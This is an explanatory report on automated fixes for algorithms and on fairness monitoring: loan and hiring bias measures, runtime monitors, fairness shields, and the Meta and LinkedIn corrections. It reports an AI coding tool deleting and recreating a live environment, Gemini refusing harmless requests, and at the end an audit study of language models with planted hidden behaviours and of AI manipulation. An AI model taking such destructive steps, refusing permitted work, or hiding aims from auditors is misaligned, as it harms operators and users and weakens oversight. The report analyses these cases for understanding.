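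In February 2026, the Financial Times reported that Amazon's cloud division, AWS, had a 13-hour interruption the previous December after engineers let the company's AI coding tool, Kiro, make changes. The newspaper's sources said Kiro chose to delete and recreate the environment it was working on.

Amazon replied that the cause was user error, specifically misconfigured access controls, not AI. It said the interruption affected one region and a single service, which customers use to analyse their spending. It also rejected the newspaper's claim that a second such incident had affected AWS.

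Amazon has an interest in defending a product it sells, but its explanation is plausible, since a person with the same permissions could also have deleted the environment. The case is still relevant to automatic repair because, if the access controls were at fault, nothing outside the tool stopped it from taking a drastic step, and the outcome depended on which action the tool selected.

### Speed and reversibility

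Whether a system should act without waiting for a person depends on how often it is right and how quickly someone can undo its mistakes. Suppose that an outage costs $1,000 per minute and an engineer would need 30 minutes to end it. An automatic action has an 80% chance of ending it immediately. If the action is wrong, it causes a further $2,000 of damage per minute until someone reverses it. The average saving from acting automatically is

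0.8 × 30 × $1,000 = $24,000

If reversing a wrong action takes two minutes, the average cost of mistakes is

0.2 × 2 × $2,000 = $800

so the system should act. If reversal takes 13 hours, the cost rises to $312,000, and the system should wait. To justify acting in that case, it would have to be right about 98% of the time. The time needed for reversal includes the time needed to notice the mistake, which can be long for a plausible patch that produces wrong results without crashing.

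Automatic systems can block an input, switch off a feature or halt a process within seconds if the operator has prepared for this and stopping is safe. They can roll back an update within minutes if engineers have checked that the old version still works with current data. A patch like ClearView's can go live just as quickly if a reliable monitor can detect the failure and remove the patch.

AI-written changes to source code need more caution. They often take tens of minutes to write and test, and even with the best agents, about a fifth of the changes that pass the usual checks are wrong. They should go through human review or a staged release that reaches only a few users at first. For actions that nobody can fully undo, such as sending payments, placing trades or deleting the only copy of data, the system needs a person's approval or a limit it cannot change.

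## Can bias be measured while an algorithm is making decisions?

A monitor can update its estimate of bias in under a millisecond after each decision, but it may need hundreds or thousands of decisions before the estimate is precise enough to act on. Someone also has to choose what to measure, because the common measures of fairness conflict.

### Three measures of fairness

Suppose an algorithm decides who gets a loan. Let D = 1 if it approves an applicant and Y = 1 if the applicant would repay, and let G be the applicant's group, A or B.

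*Demographic parity* holds if the algorithm approves the same share of each group:

P(D = 1 | G = A) = P(D = 1 | G = B)

*Equal opportunity* holds if it approves the same share of the people in each group who would repay:

P(D = 1 | Y = 1, G = A) = P(D = 1 | Y = 1, G = B)

*Equal predictive value* holds if the same share of approved applicants in each group would repay:

P(Y = 1 | D = 1, G = A) = P(Y = 1 | D = 1, G = B)

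Demographic parity can flag a process that treats everyone alike. Baumeister and colleagues give the example of a university where men and women tend to apply to different departments. Suppose one department accepts 60% of its applicants and another 20%. If 80 of 100 men apply to the first and 80 of 100 women to the second, the university accepts 52% of the men and 28% of the women, although each department accepts men and women at the same rate. Comparing men and women within each department removes the gap, but someone has to decide beforehand that the choice of department is a legitimate reason for different acceptance rates.

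Equal opportunity doesn't account for discrimination that affects the outcome Y itself. For example, Kusner and Loftus (2020) point out in *The long road to fairer algorithms* that employers who discriminate against disabled people make it harder for them to repay a loan. Equal predictive value counts only the people the algorithm approves. A bank could satisfy this measure while approving only a handful of people from group B, as long as they repaid as often as the people it approved from group A.

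Real systems rarely meet these equations exactly, so users set a tolerance. The result can depend on whether the tolerance applies to the difference between groups' rates or to their ratio. Under the 80% rule of the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, every group's acceptance rate should be at least 80% of the highest group's. If a company hires 5% of male applicants and 3% of female applicants, the gap of two percentage points is within the ten-point limit that Baumeister's team used in its main tests. But the company fails the 80% rule, because 3% is only 60% of 5%.

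### Why the measures conflict

The conflict is easiest to see in a tool that flags some defendants as likely to reoffend. Four rates describe how it performs in a group:

- the base rate p, the share of people who reoffend
- the predictive value PPV, the share of flagged people who reoffend
- the miss rate FNR, the share of reoffenders the tool doesn't flag
- the false positive rate FPR, the share of non-reoffenders it does flag

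Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, linked them in one equation:

FPR = p/(1 − p) · (1 − PPV)/PPV · (1 − FNR)

Once three of the rates are fixed, so is the fourth. Suppose the tool has a predictive value of 70% and a miss rate of 30% in both groups, but 50% of group A and 30% of group B reoffend. Out of 1,000 people in group A, 500 reoffend and the tool flags 350 of them. Since 70% of its flags are right, it must flag 500 people in total, including 150 of the 500 who do not reoffend, a false positive rate of 30%. Out of 1,000 people in group B, it flags 210 of the 300 who reoffend and 90 of the 700 who do not, a false positive rate of about 13%. People who do not reoffend are therefore more than twice as likely to be flagged in group A as in group B.

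Flagging more people in group B could equalise the false positive rates at 30%. The tool would then flag 210 non-reoffenders in group B alongside the 210 reoffenders, so only half of its flags there would be correct, compared with 70% in group A. Lowering group A's false positive rate to 13% would also equalise the rates and could keep the predictive value at 0.7, but the tool would then miss 70% of the reoffenders in group A.

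The conflict disappears if the base rates are equal or the predictions are perfect. Otherwise, more computing power and better code can reduce the errors but can't satisfy every measure at once. COMPAS became the best-known example in 2016. The news organisation ProPublica reported that Black defendants who did not reoffend were more likely than white ones to be labelled high-risk. Northpointe, the tool's developer, replied that the label was about equally reliable for both groups. Both claims can be true of the same tool. A repair system told to "remove bias" therefore has no definite task until someone chooses a measure, and with it which errors to accept.

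### How a runtime monitor works

Once a measure is chosen, a monitor can estimate it from the target's decisions. *Monitoring Algorithmic Fairness* (Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues, 2023) presents monitors that need no access to the target's code or weights. The method assumes that the target and the people it judges form a Markov chain, a process in which the probability of the next event depends only on the current one. In the lending example, an applicant arrives from one of the groups, the bank approves or refuses the loan, and an approved applicant repays or defaults. The probabilities of these events can be unknown, but they have to stay the same, so retraining the target would break the assumption.

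For demographic parity, the monitor pairs each decision about someone in group A with one about someone in group B. A pair counts as +1 if the bank approved only the applicant from A, −1 if it approved only the one from B, and 0 if it treated them alike. The average of these values estimates the gap in approval rates. When the nth pair arrives with value w, the monitor updates the average μ:

new μ = (μ · (n − 1) + w) / n

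Suppose the average is 0.12 after 400 pairs and the next pair counts as +1. The new average is (0.12 × 400 + 1)/401 ≈ 0.122. The margin of error, recalculated with the cautious formula from the first section, shrinks from 13.58 to 13.56 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval for the gap therefore runs from about −1 to 26 points, which doesn't rule out equal treatment.

Applicants don't arrive in pairs, so if 50 people from group A apply in a row, the monitor would have to store the decisions about them until enough people from group B applied. Henzinger and colleagues instead store only the number of applicants and approvals in each group, and recreate the individual decisions in a random order when they need them. This is valid if the probabilities are fixed, because the order then carries no information.

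Researchers tested the monitors on simulated lending and college admissions, where they knew the true values. The admissions monitor estimated how much money qualified students needed to spend, for example on private tuition, to reach the college's cut-off. Each update took less than a millisecond on average on a 2017 laptop, and no monitor stored more than about 100 numbers.

Henzinger and colleagues also built a Bayesian version, which starts from a prior belief about the target and revises it after each decision. It reaches a precise estimate sooner if the prior is good. In the simulations, though, its results varied drastically with the prior, and its intervals often missed the true value. The researchers argue that this isn't an error, since a Bayesian interval is only meant to be right relative to the prior. But the choice of prior matters in practice, because a company that starts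 from a strong belief in its own fairness will get its first alarm later.

### Streams, priors and false alarms

Baumeister and colleagues treat the target's activity as a stream of timestamped events and group the events that concern the same person. This allows rules with deadlines, such as counting only offences within two years of a COMPAS assessment. Their monitor also uses a prior to avoid false alarms in the first few decisions. If the target has accepted k of n people in a group, the estimated acceptance rate is

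(k + γκ) / (n + κ)

where γ is the rate the user expects and κ is how many imaginary earlier decisions that expectation is worth. In their hiring simulation, γ was 0.5 and κ was 24. If the company has hired 2 of the first 10 women, the monitor estimates 14/34, or 41%, instead of 20%. After 20 hires out of 100, the estimate is 32/124, or 26%, so the prior has lost most of its influence.

To find good settings for the monitor, the researchers simulated 2,000 rounds of 100 university seminar applicants for each of several selection methods. With a ten-point threshold and κ at 80, selecting students at random set off 187 times as many alarms as a method designed to equalise acceptance rates. With κ at 30, random selection set off only about six times as many, so the monitor distinguished the two methods much less clearly.

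A lottery gives everyone the same chance, but a single draw can still favour one group. Whether a bias alarm about that draw is false depends on what the alarm is meant to detect. Cano and colleagues distinguish the gap between groups in the decisions made so far from the gap in the algorithm's underlying tendencies. Counting the decisions gives the first gap exactly, but the second has to be estimated statistically. The second gap is the one that indicates whether the algorithm needs repair.

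FairMon, the same team's 2026 tool, makes such rules easier to write. Its language has an operator for conditional probabilities, so a user can write demographic parity in one line that looks much like the formula. With it, Baumeister and colleagues shortened half of their COMPAS rule from 30 lines to 13. The tool plots the estimates as they change and marks violations in red. Its two test cases, COMPAS and moderation decisions from Google Play, both used stored records, so they show that the tool can process real data but not that anyone would act on its warnings in time.

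The Google Play test also avoided the common difficulty of needing personal data, because each record included the language of the content. Fetching the records can take longer than analysing them. Instagram sends the same EU database about 5.5 million records per day, and FairMon cut the loading time for one rule by 93% by requesting only the 380,000 it needed.

### How many decisions a verdict takes

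Statistical speed depends on how many people the target judges. The usual approximation for the number of decisions needed in each group is

n = 1.96² · (r_A(1 − r_A) + r_B(1 − r_B)) / m²

where r_A and r_B are the two acceptance rates, m is the margin of error, and 1.96 corresponds to 95% confidence. If both rates are near 50%, a margin of five percentage points requires

3.84 × 0.5 / 0.0025 ≈ 770

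decisions per group. That is four times as many as for a margin of ten points, because halving the margin always quadruples the number. The more cautious bound that Henzinger and colleagues use requires about 2,950 per group.

Bias takes longer to measure for small groups. If group B makes up half of all applicants, the monitor needs about 1,540 decisions in total. If group B makes up 10%, it needs about 4,270, and at 1% it needs nearly 39,000. A monitor may therefore assess bias between men and women quickly but take years to do so for older women from a small ethnic minority.

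These figures also assume that the user checks the result once, at a time fixed in advance. A monitor that checks constantly has many chances to be wrong. If each check has a 5% chance of error, 20 checks on separate batches of decisions have a 64% chance (1 − 0.95^20) of producing at least one error. Checks on a growing record overlap, so the risk rises more slowly, but Cano and colleagues note that a monitor of this kind will almost surely make a mistake eventually. They give a wider margin that holds at every step at once. Narrowing that margin to five percentage points for a single group's acceptance rate takes about 3,700 decisions, compared with 740 for a single check under the same kind of cautious bound.

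Waiting for more data doesn't help if the algorithm being monitored changes in the meantime. A lender that decides 20 applications from each group per day needs more than five weeks to reach 770 decisions per group. If it retrains its model every 30 days, the monitor gets at most 600 decisions per group from each version, and the margin never falls below 5.7 points. FairMon can restrict its estimate to a recent period to respond sooner to changes, but a one-week window would leave this lender with a margin of nearly 12 points.

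The applicants can change too, partly because of the target's decisions. In *Runtime Monitoring of Dynamic Fairness Properties* (2023), Henzinger's team describes a bank that approves eligible people from both groups at the same rate. If many borrowers in the poorer group default, that group's average credit score falls further, so a policy that satisfies equal opportunity can widen the gap between the groups. Their monitor tracks the difference in average scores, but it has to know how much each repayment or default changes a score. Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable, because an algorithm that treats both groups equally for 10,000 decisions and then stops has the same record up to that point as one that stays fair.

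### When nobody has recorded the group

All of these monitors need data on which group each person belongs to. An organisation without this data can guess the group from names or addresses, but wrong guesses usually make the gap between groups look smaller than it is.

Suppose a lender approves 50% of applicants from one group and 30% from a second group of equal size, and guesses the group correctly for 80% of applicants. Of the applicants it places in the first group, 80% belong there and 20% belong to the second, so their approval rate is 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 30% = 46%. The rate for those it places in the second group is 34%. The measured gap is therefore 12 percentage points instead of 20, and detecting the smaller gap takes almost three times as many decisions. This assumes that wrong guesses are unrelated to the lender's decisions. If the guesses are worst for the people it tends to refuse,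 the measured gap could be too large or too small.

Leaving group membership out of the target's inputs doesn't solve the problem either, because other inputs often carry the same information. Without a record of group membership, nobody can check whether they do.

### When outcomes are late or missing

Measuring equal opportunity and equal predictive value requires knowing outcomes, which can take years to arrive, as with COMPAS. Some outcomes are never known, such as whether the people a bank refused loans would have repaid them.

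Equal predictive value avoids this difficulty because it concerns only approved applicants, but equal opportunity includes everyone who would have repaid. Henzinger and colleagues rearrange it with Bayes' rule, a standard formula for reversing conditional probabilities:

P(D = 1 | Y = 1, G) = P(Y = 1 | D = 1, G) · P(D = 1 | G) / P(Y = 1 | G)

The monitor can estimate both terms in the numerator from the bank's records. The denominator is the share of all applicants in the group who would repay, including those the bank refused, and the monitor treats it as already known.

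The verdict can depend entirely on the assumed share of all applicants who would repay. Suppose the bank approves 50% of group A and 30% of group B, and 90% of approved applicants in each group repay. If 75% of all applicants in A would repay, the bank approves 0.45/0.75 = 60% of A's good borrowers. If 60% of all applicants in B would repay, it approves only 0.27/0.60 = 45% of B's good borrowers and is treating them worse. If only 45% would repay, it approves 0.27/0.45 = 60% of them, the same rate as for A. The bank's records fit both assumptions about B equally well.

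The bank could find out by approving a random sample of the applicants it would normally refuse and waiting to see who repays. The defaults would cost it money, and the equivalent experiment with defendants or patients may be unacceptable.

### When the algorithm predicts the wrong quantity

Even a complete record can mislead if the recorded outcome isn't what people care about. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), by Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, examined an algorithm that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. By industry estimates, tools of this type score about 200 million people in the United States each year.

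The researchers obtained the scores, insurance claims and health records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The hospital automatically selected patients for the programme if their scores were in the top 3%, and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th percentile. The algorithm did not use race as an input.

Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. At the threshold for automatic selection, they had 4.8 chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for white patients. They also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia.

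The cause was that the developer had trained the algorithm to predict how much a patient's care would cost, as a stand-in for how much care the patient would need. Obermeyer and colleagues found that it predicted cost about equally well for both groups. Among patients with the median score, the following year's costs averaged $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients. But Black patients generated $1,801 less in costs per year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. All the patients had insurance, so the researchers point to other barriers, such as transport, childcare and lack of trust in doctors. Because less money was spent on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, the algorithm underestimated Black patients' need for care even though it predicted their costs accurately.

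A monitor that compared the scores with later costs would have found almost nothing wrong, however many patients it observed, because the flaw was in using costs as the standard for checking the scores. The whole industry shared this flaw. When the Society of Actuaries evaluated the ten most widely used algorithms, it too judged their accuracy by how well they predicted costs.

To estimate the effect on the programme, the researchers simulated a fairer selection. They repeatedly replaced the healthiest white patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it, until Black and white patients at the threshold were equally healthy. The share of Black patients among those automatically selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. This simulation used the patients' actual health, which no algorithm would know in advance.

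The researchers therefore also trained three new models on the hospital's data, again without race as an input. One predicted total costs, another predicted avoidable costs from emergencies and hospital stays, and the third predicted how many chronic conditions would flare up. They tested the models on patients whose data they had not used for training. In the highest-risk group, 14.1% of patients were Black when the model predicted total costs and 26.7% when it predicted chronic conditions. The training method and the kind of data were the same, so the difference came from what each model predicted.

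The change made the model somewhat worse at finding expensive patients. The 3% of patients with the highest predicted costs accounted for 16.5% of all costs, while the 3% with the most predicted chronic conditions accounted for 12.1%. A hospital that mainly wants to save money might prefer the model that predicts costs, and one that wants to help the sickest patients would prefer the model that predicts chronic conditions. A repair system could train both and report the difference, but someone would have to specify what the programme is for.

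Doctors corrected only a little of the bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. The share would have been 18.3% if the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores, and 26.9% if it had picked the patients with the worst predicted health at each score level.

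## Can biased decisions be corrected as they are made?

Software can override individual decisions fast enough to keep the gap between two groups' acceptance rates within a fixed limit. Meta and LinkedIn have used similar corrections on live services. But a system can meet such a limit by rejecting everyone, or by treating two equally qualified people differently because one applied a day later, so a smaller gap is weak evidence that a correction helped anyone.

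### Fairness shields

Suppose a company must accept at least 40% of the applicants from some group, and the target has accepted 40 of the first 100. If the target rejects the next applicant, the rate falls to 40/101, or 39.6%, so a shield has to turn that rejection into an acceptance. The shield can let the next rejection stand, because 41/102 is 40.2%. It must override the one after that, because 41/103 is 39.8%.

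This simple shield acts only at the last moment, but Cano and colleagues designed a fairness shield that plans ahead. The operator sets a hard limit on the gap between two groups and a horizon, the number of decisions after which the limit must hold. For each applicant, among the choices that still guarantee the limit at the horizon, the shield makes the one with the lowest expected total penalty for overrides.

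The method works backwards from the end. Let v(s) be the lowest expected cost of all remaining overrides in state s, which records how many people from each group have applied and how many the shield has accepted. At the horizon,

v(s) = 0 if the gap is within the limit, and ∞ if it is not

and before the horizon,

v(s) = Σ θ(x) · min{ v(s after keeping), c + v(s after overriding) }

The sum covers every possible next applicant x, θ(x) is the probability that x comes next, and c is the penalty for overriding the recommendation for x. The infinite penalty makes the limit strict, because avoiding overrides can never outweigh it.

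Suppose the horizon is 20 applicants, ten from each group, and the groups' acceptance rates may differ by at most 15 percentage points. The company has accepted 6 of the 10 applicants from group A and 4 of the first 8 from group B. It has to accept at least one of the last two from B, because accepting only 4 of the 10 would leave a gap of 20 points. Each override carries a penalty of 1, and the target recommends 40% of the applicants from B.

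If the target rejects the ninth applicant from B, the shield could override the decision for a penalty of 1. If it waits, it must accept the tenth applicant, and there is a 60% chance that this will require an override. The expected penalty for waiting is therefore 0.6, so the shield lets the rejection stand. If the ninth applicant were a borderline case with an override penalty of only 0.5, the shield would accept that person immediately.

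The shield needs only the counts of past decisions, not their order, so a computer can calculate the whole table in advance. For 100 decisions under demographic parity (equal acceptance rates), this took about one second.

Cano and colleagues tested the shields on four standard datasets about income, bank marketing, credit and reoffending. Without a shield, the classifiers exceeded the limit in 44% of cases for demographic parity and 65% for equal opportunity, which compares acceptance rates among qualified people only. With a shield, they never exceeded it. The guarantee covers every run even if the estimate of θ is bad, which only makes the shield interfere more than necessary.

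However, the guarantee applies at the horizon, and most companies keep making decisions after that. Restarting the same shield for each new period can fail badly. Suppose 1 person from group A and 99 from group B apply in the first period, and the company rejects them all. In the second period, 99 from A and 1 from B apply, and it accepts them all. The gap is zero in each period, but overall the company has accepted 99% of group A and 1% of group B.

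A "dynamic" shield avoids this by recalculating its plan from the full record at the start of each period. It met the limit in every simulated run, although the theory guarantees this only if enough people from both groups apply. If the record reaches a point from which the shield can't recover, the shield stops intervening until the next period (Cano Córdoba, 2025, *Towards Responsible AI*). An operator would need a separate alarm to notice.

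The shields also reduced accuracy. With a limit of ten points, the average loss was at most 9% for demographic parity, but for equal opportunity it ranged from about 2% to 60%, depending mainly on the dataset. A shield for equal opportunity receives data on whether an applicant was qualified only after the decision, so it has to allow for every possible outcome. Some of the lost accuracy may not be real, because the outcomes in the datasets may themselves reflect bias.

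### Energy shields

Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2026), in *Energy Shields for Fairness*, propose a gentler method called an energy shield, which overrides decisions at random and is more likely to do so as the imbalance grows. The operator chooses a pivot, the rate towards which the shield pushes, and a curve that gives the override probability, which is zero at the pivot and rises on both sides.

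Suppose that the target accepts 30% of applicants, the pivot is 50%, and the override probability is

3(x − 0.5)²

where x is the share of applicants accepted so far. When x is 30%, the shield overrides 12% of rejections. New applicants then have an acceptance rate of 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.12 = 38.4%, which pulls x up. When x is 40%, the shield overrides only 3% of rejections, and the rate for new applicants is 32.1%, which pulls x down. In the long run, x settles where it equals the rate for new applicants:

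x = 0.3 + 0.7 · 3(x − 0.5)²

The solution is about 34.8%. At that point the shield overrides 7% of rejections, or just under 5% of all decisions.

This shield raises the rate only about a quarter of the way from 30% to 50%, because it overrides rejections less often as the rate approaches the pivot. Replacing the 3 with a 4, the largest value that keeps the probability from exceeding 1, would raise the final rate only to 35.7%. To hold the rate at 50%, a shield would have to keep overriding 29% of rejections (0.2/0.7) at that rate, so the operator would need a pivot above 50% and a steeper curve.

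Cano and colleagues also built a version for the gap between two groups and compared it with their earlier shields on sequences of 500 decisions. The energy shield left an average gap of 2.6 percentage points after about 25 overrides, while the dynamic shield left 7.2 points after about 6. Both gaps were within the test's 15-point limit, so whether the smaller gap justifies about four times as many overrides depends on the use.

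The 34.8% figure assumes the target's own acceptance rate never changes. If the rate is fixed but unknown, the shield can estimate it from past decisions and still reach its goal. If the rate changes, for example because the company retrains the target, Cano and colleagues can guarantee only a range, which is about 23% to 77% for the curve above. The result would settle at the lower end if the target began rejecting everyone.

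Fairness shields likewise assume a stable mix of applicants. Cano Córdoba acknowledges that this assumption leaves out feedback, such as past rejections discouraging people from applying.

A long record is also slow to correct. Cano and colleagues prove in their 2025 paper on runtime fairness that the decision at step t can move the running average by at most 1/t. If a company installed a shield after 10,000 decisions with an acceptance rate of 30%, it would take 1,667 acceptances in a row to raise the overall rate to 40%. An operator could start a new count instead, but that would ignore the people the target had already rejected.

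### Housing advertisements on Facebook

In June 2022, the US government alleged that Meta's system for delivering housing advertisements discriminated by race, sex and other protected characteristics. An advertiser chooses who is eligible to see an ad, and Meta's algorithms select which of those people see it. Under the settlement, summarised in the Justice Department's *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc., f/k/a Facebook, Inc. (S.D.N.Y.)*, Meta paid $115,054, the maximum penalty under the Fair Housing Act at the time, and agreed to build a correction called the Variance Reduction System.

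Meta's *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (2023) announced the system's launch for US housing ads and plans to extend it to employment and credit ads. Once enough people have seen an ad, the system compares the make-up of this audience with that of everyone eligible to see it. It then adjusts delivery to narrow the difference and measures again as the campaign continues. Meta estimates users' race and ethnicity from their surnames and where they live, and adds random noise to the totals to protect individual users' privacy.

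In the settlement, "variance" means the difference between the two audiences. If women make up 50% of the eligible audience but receive 42% of an ad's impressions (the times it appears on a screen), the variance for sex is 8%. The table shows results from the first reporting period for ads with more than 1,000 impressions.

| Variance | Required share of ads | Actual share |
|---|---|---|
| Sex, 10% or less | 82.6% | 89.7% |
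| Sex, 5% or less | 73.2% | 81.6% |
| Estimated race or ethnicity, 10% or less | 72.2% | 77.2% |
| Estimated race or ethnicity, 5% or less | 54.3% | 56.7% |

Meta met all four targets, but nearly a quarter of the ads still had a variance above 10% for race or ethnicity. Guidehouse, the outside reviewer, recalculated the shares and got the same figures as Meta. It used aggregated data from Meta, so it could catch mistakes in the calculation more easily than faults in the data.

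The agreement on these targets provided for court oversight and regular review until 27 June 2026, according to the Justice Department. Unless the court extended that period, the settlement no longer requires Meta to submit to outside checks.

Researchers from Princeton and the University of Southern California tested the system with real ads. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) reports that it reduced variance but raised the advertiser's cost for each person reached, so fewer people saw the ad on a fixed budget. The researchers also criticise the settlement for counting impressions instead of people, and for letting Meta apply the correction only to small advertisers.

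An example with invented numbers shows why it matters whether impressions or people are counted. Suppose half of the eligible people are women. An ad reaches 600 men once each and 200 women twice each, so women receive 400 of the 1,000 impressions. Meta could equalise the impressions by showing the ad to 500 men once each and 250 women twice each. The variance would fall from 10% to zero, but twice as many men as women would see the ad. The ad would also reach 750 people instead of 800, which would raise the cost per person by almost 7%.

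The researchers also tested their own method, which reached more people in every group at a lower cost to advertisers. The higher cost therefore resulted from Meta's design and could be avoided without giving up fairness. Upturn's *Minimum Standards and an Evaluation of Meta's Variance Reduction System* (2025) presents the analysis for lawyers and enforcement agencies, who may negotiate the next such settlement.

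### LinkedIn's search results

LinkedIn corrects the order in which it lists job candidates instead of overriding yes-or-no decisions. When recruiters search for candidates, a model ranks everyone who matches the query. Another program then reorders the list so that the shares of women and men near the top roughly match their shares among all matching candidates (Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi, 2019, *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems*).

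If 40% of the matching candidates are women, the top 5 results must include at least two women and the top 10 at least four. The program fills the list from the top, normally picking the highest-scoring candidate left. When a group is about to fall below its minimum, the program picks the best remaining candidate from that group instead, without needing to change the model or its scores.

In a live experiment, the share of searches with representative results rose from 33% to 95% when LinkedIn reordered the results. LinkedIn found no significant change in business measures such as the number of messages recruiters sent and candidates accepted. It then introduced the reordering for all users of its recruiting product.

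This is good evidence that a simple correction can work at scale, though LinkedIn evaluated its own system. The main result is about who appears on the page, not who gets hired. The correction also uses the pool of matching candidates as its standard. If women are less likely than men to list a skill they have, they will be underrepresented in both the pool and the reordered list.

### Language models that screen applicants

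A language model that reads job applications can be biased even when it is instructed not to be. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, compared such instructions with a change inside the model. They gave models otherwise equivalent applications that signalled different races and genders, and asked whether to offer an interview.

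Earlier studies had found that a simple instruction not to discriminate could remove the bias. Karvonen and Marks found that this often stopped working once the prompt included realistic details, such as a description of the company or a rule to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Interview rates then differed by up to 12 percentage points between groups. The models favoured Black over white candidates and women over men. They could also infer race from clues such as the name of a college, and their written reasoning gave no sign of the bias.

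The internal change alters the model's activations, the numbers it computes while it processes text. Karvonen and Marks looked for a direction in these numbers that separates, for example, applications with typically Black names from those with typically white names. While the model runs, their method sets the activations for every application to the same neutral value along that direction. The bias fell below 2.5 points in every test, and usually below one point, while the models performed almost as well as before on other tasks.

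This edit works in real time and leaves the weights unchanged, but it requires access to the model's internals. A company that uses a commercial model through its public interface can normally change the prompt but not the activations. The models in the study are more than a year old, and newer versions may respond differently to both methods.

Other researchers have found gender bias in both directions. David Rozado tested 22 language models in 2025 and also found a preference for women, who won about 57% of the comparisons between equally qualified candidates. In 2024, Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan tested a different kind of language model, which matches résumés to job descriptions, and found that it usually favoured white-associated and male-associated names. A correction that always favoured women would reduce the gender bias that Wilson and Caliskan found but worsen the bias that Rozado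 found. Neither study tested whether the internal edit corrects these biases.

### Equality by making people worse off

Philosophers call it "levelling down" to achieve equality by taking something away from the better-off group without giving it to anyone else. Demographic parity allows this. Cano and colleagues point out that a shield can always meet its limit by rejecting everyone. An optimal shield may have to do this if the groups arrive in a very uneven order. If only one person from group B applies, that group's acceptance rate will be either 0% or 100%. With a ten-point limit, the company must have accepted at most 10% or at least 90% of group A.

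Their results on German credit data may be an example. Without a shield, the classifiers were right about 75% of the time, and 70% of applicants were good risks. A shield that rejected everyone would be right only 30% of the time, a relative drop of 60%, which is close to the largest loss in their tests. But they don't report acceptance rates, so this is only a possible explanation.

According to *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, the settlement with Meta also permits levelling down, meaning Meta could comply by showing an ad to fewer people in the group that had seen it most.

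Operators can reduce this risk by setting a minimum acceptance rate for each group as well as a maximum gap. They could also penalise a shield more for turning an acceptance into a rejection than for the reverse, but this alone won't prevent levelling down, because the shield will incur any finite penalty to stay within the hard limit. A minimum acceptance rate also has a drawback, since a lender that must approve more people will have more defaults.

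### Timing and luck

Under the 40% floor described above, three equally qualified people who apply one after another could receive different decisions. If the target would reject all three, the shield accepts the first, lets the second rejection stand and accepts the third. The second applicant could reasonably object that only their place in the queue set them apart from the other two.

One reply is that the shield should concentrate on borderline cases, where the target is least confident. Cano and colleagues allow for this by letting the override cost depend on the target's confidence, although their experiments used the same cost for everyone. Another solution is an energy shield, which in the earlier example gives every rejected applicant about a 7% chance of an override once the rate has settled, whenever they apply. Applicants then gain nothing by arriving at the right moment, but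 chance decides which of them get an override.

Ordinary hiring also depends on timing, because a company may turn away a strong candidate when it has just filled the post. But a shield's decision depends on how the target treated other members of the applicant's group, and that reason is harder to justify to a rejected applicant than a lack of vacancies.

### Legal limits on using group membership

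US employment law restricts this kind of correction. Since 1991, the Civil Rights Act has prohibited employers from adjusting employment test scores, or using different cut-offs, based on race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. A fairness shield that reversed a test result because of an applicant's sex would probably break this rule, even if it reduced a real disparity.

In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled against the city of New Haven, which had discarded the results of a firefighter promotion exam because white candidates had done much better than Black candidates. The court held that an employer needs strong evidence that it would otherwise be liable for discrimination before it takes such a step. It also said employers may consider, before giving a test, how to design it so that everyone has a fair opportunity. In US hiring, it is therefore legally safer to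 redesign an algorithm in advance than to override its decisions as it makes them.

Methods that don't treat people differently based on their group may face fewer objections. Karvonen and Marks's edit makes a model less sensitive to race and gender, so it gives no group a bonus. Meta's system works with group totals, and a federal court approved the settlement that required it. But even these methods need group data to find the bias or test whether the correction worked.

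### Google's overcorrection

In February 2024, Google paused its Gemini chatbot's ability to generate pictures of people, about three weeks after launching the feature. Users had asked for pictures of German soldiers from 1943 and received some that showed Black and Asian people in Nazi-era uniforms. Some pictures of America's founders were similarly inaccurate.

Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president at Google, said that the company had tuned the feature to show a range of people but had not accounted for requests where a range was clearly wrong. The model had also become far more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests.

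Image generators learn from pictures in which some groups are rare, so a request for a doctor or a football player may produce only one kind of person. Google was trying to correct this. Adding variety is sensible when the request leaves the person's appearance open, but it introduces errors when the request specifies a historical setting. The inaccurate soldiers would have passed a test that measured only the variety of people in the pictures.

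Google switched the feature off within days of the complaints. It did not offer pictures of people again until late August, and at first only to some paying users.

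## Can an auditor tell that an algorithm is built to manipulate?

An auditor can often find a hidden aim if they know roughly what to look for, but nobody can yet show that a complex system has no such aim. In a 2026 experiment on 56 language models with planted behaviours, an auditing agent with the most useful tool identified the behaviour in 58% of its attempts. On the models that best resisted auditing, its success rate averaged 22% across tools. The researchers had defined each behaviour in advance, whereas the auditor of a real system first has to decide what would count as manipulation.

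### Incentive, intent, covertness and harm

Researchers have not agreed on a definition of manipulation by AI. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) found in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* that the competing definitions draw on four elements: incentive, intent, covertness and harm.

A system has an *incentive* to influence people if doing so increases its reward during training. Suppose a company trains a video recommender to maximise engagement, meaning clicks, viewing time and other signs of attention. Steering users into a long series could increase the recommender's reward, because people who have already spent hours on something tend to continue even when they no longer enjoy it. But a system can have such an incentive without learning to act on it.

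A system has *intent* in this sense if its behaviour makes sense as the result of planning how to affect some objective. This distinguishes a systematic pattern from an accident and doesn't imply consciousness. One proposed test is to change the circumstances and see whether the system adapts in a way that preserves its influence. If users lose interest in long series and the recommender starts keeping them watching in another way, its influence is probably not an accident.

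*Covertness* is the degree to which people are unaware of how a system is trying to change them. Carroll and colleagues argue that influence people know about is persuasion if they agree to it and coercion if they don't. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) accepts covertness as a good proxy for manipulation but warns against linking the two too closely. For example, a player may know exactly why a game offers a reward for logging in every day, and still return against their better judgement.

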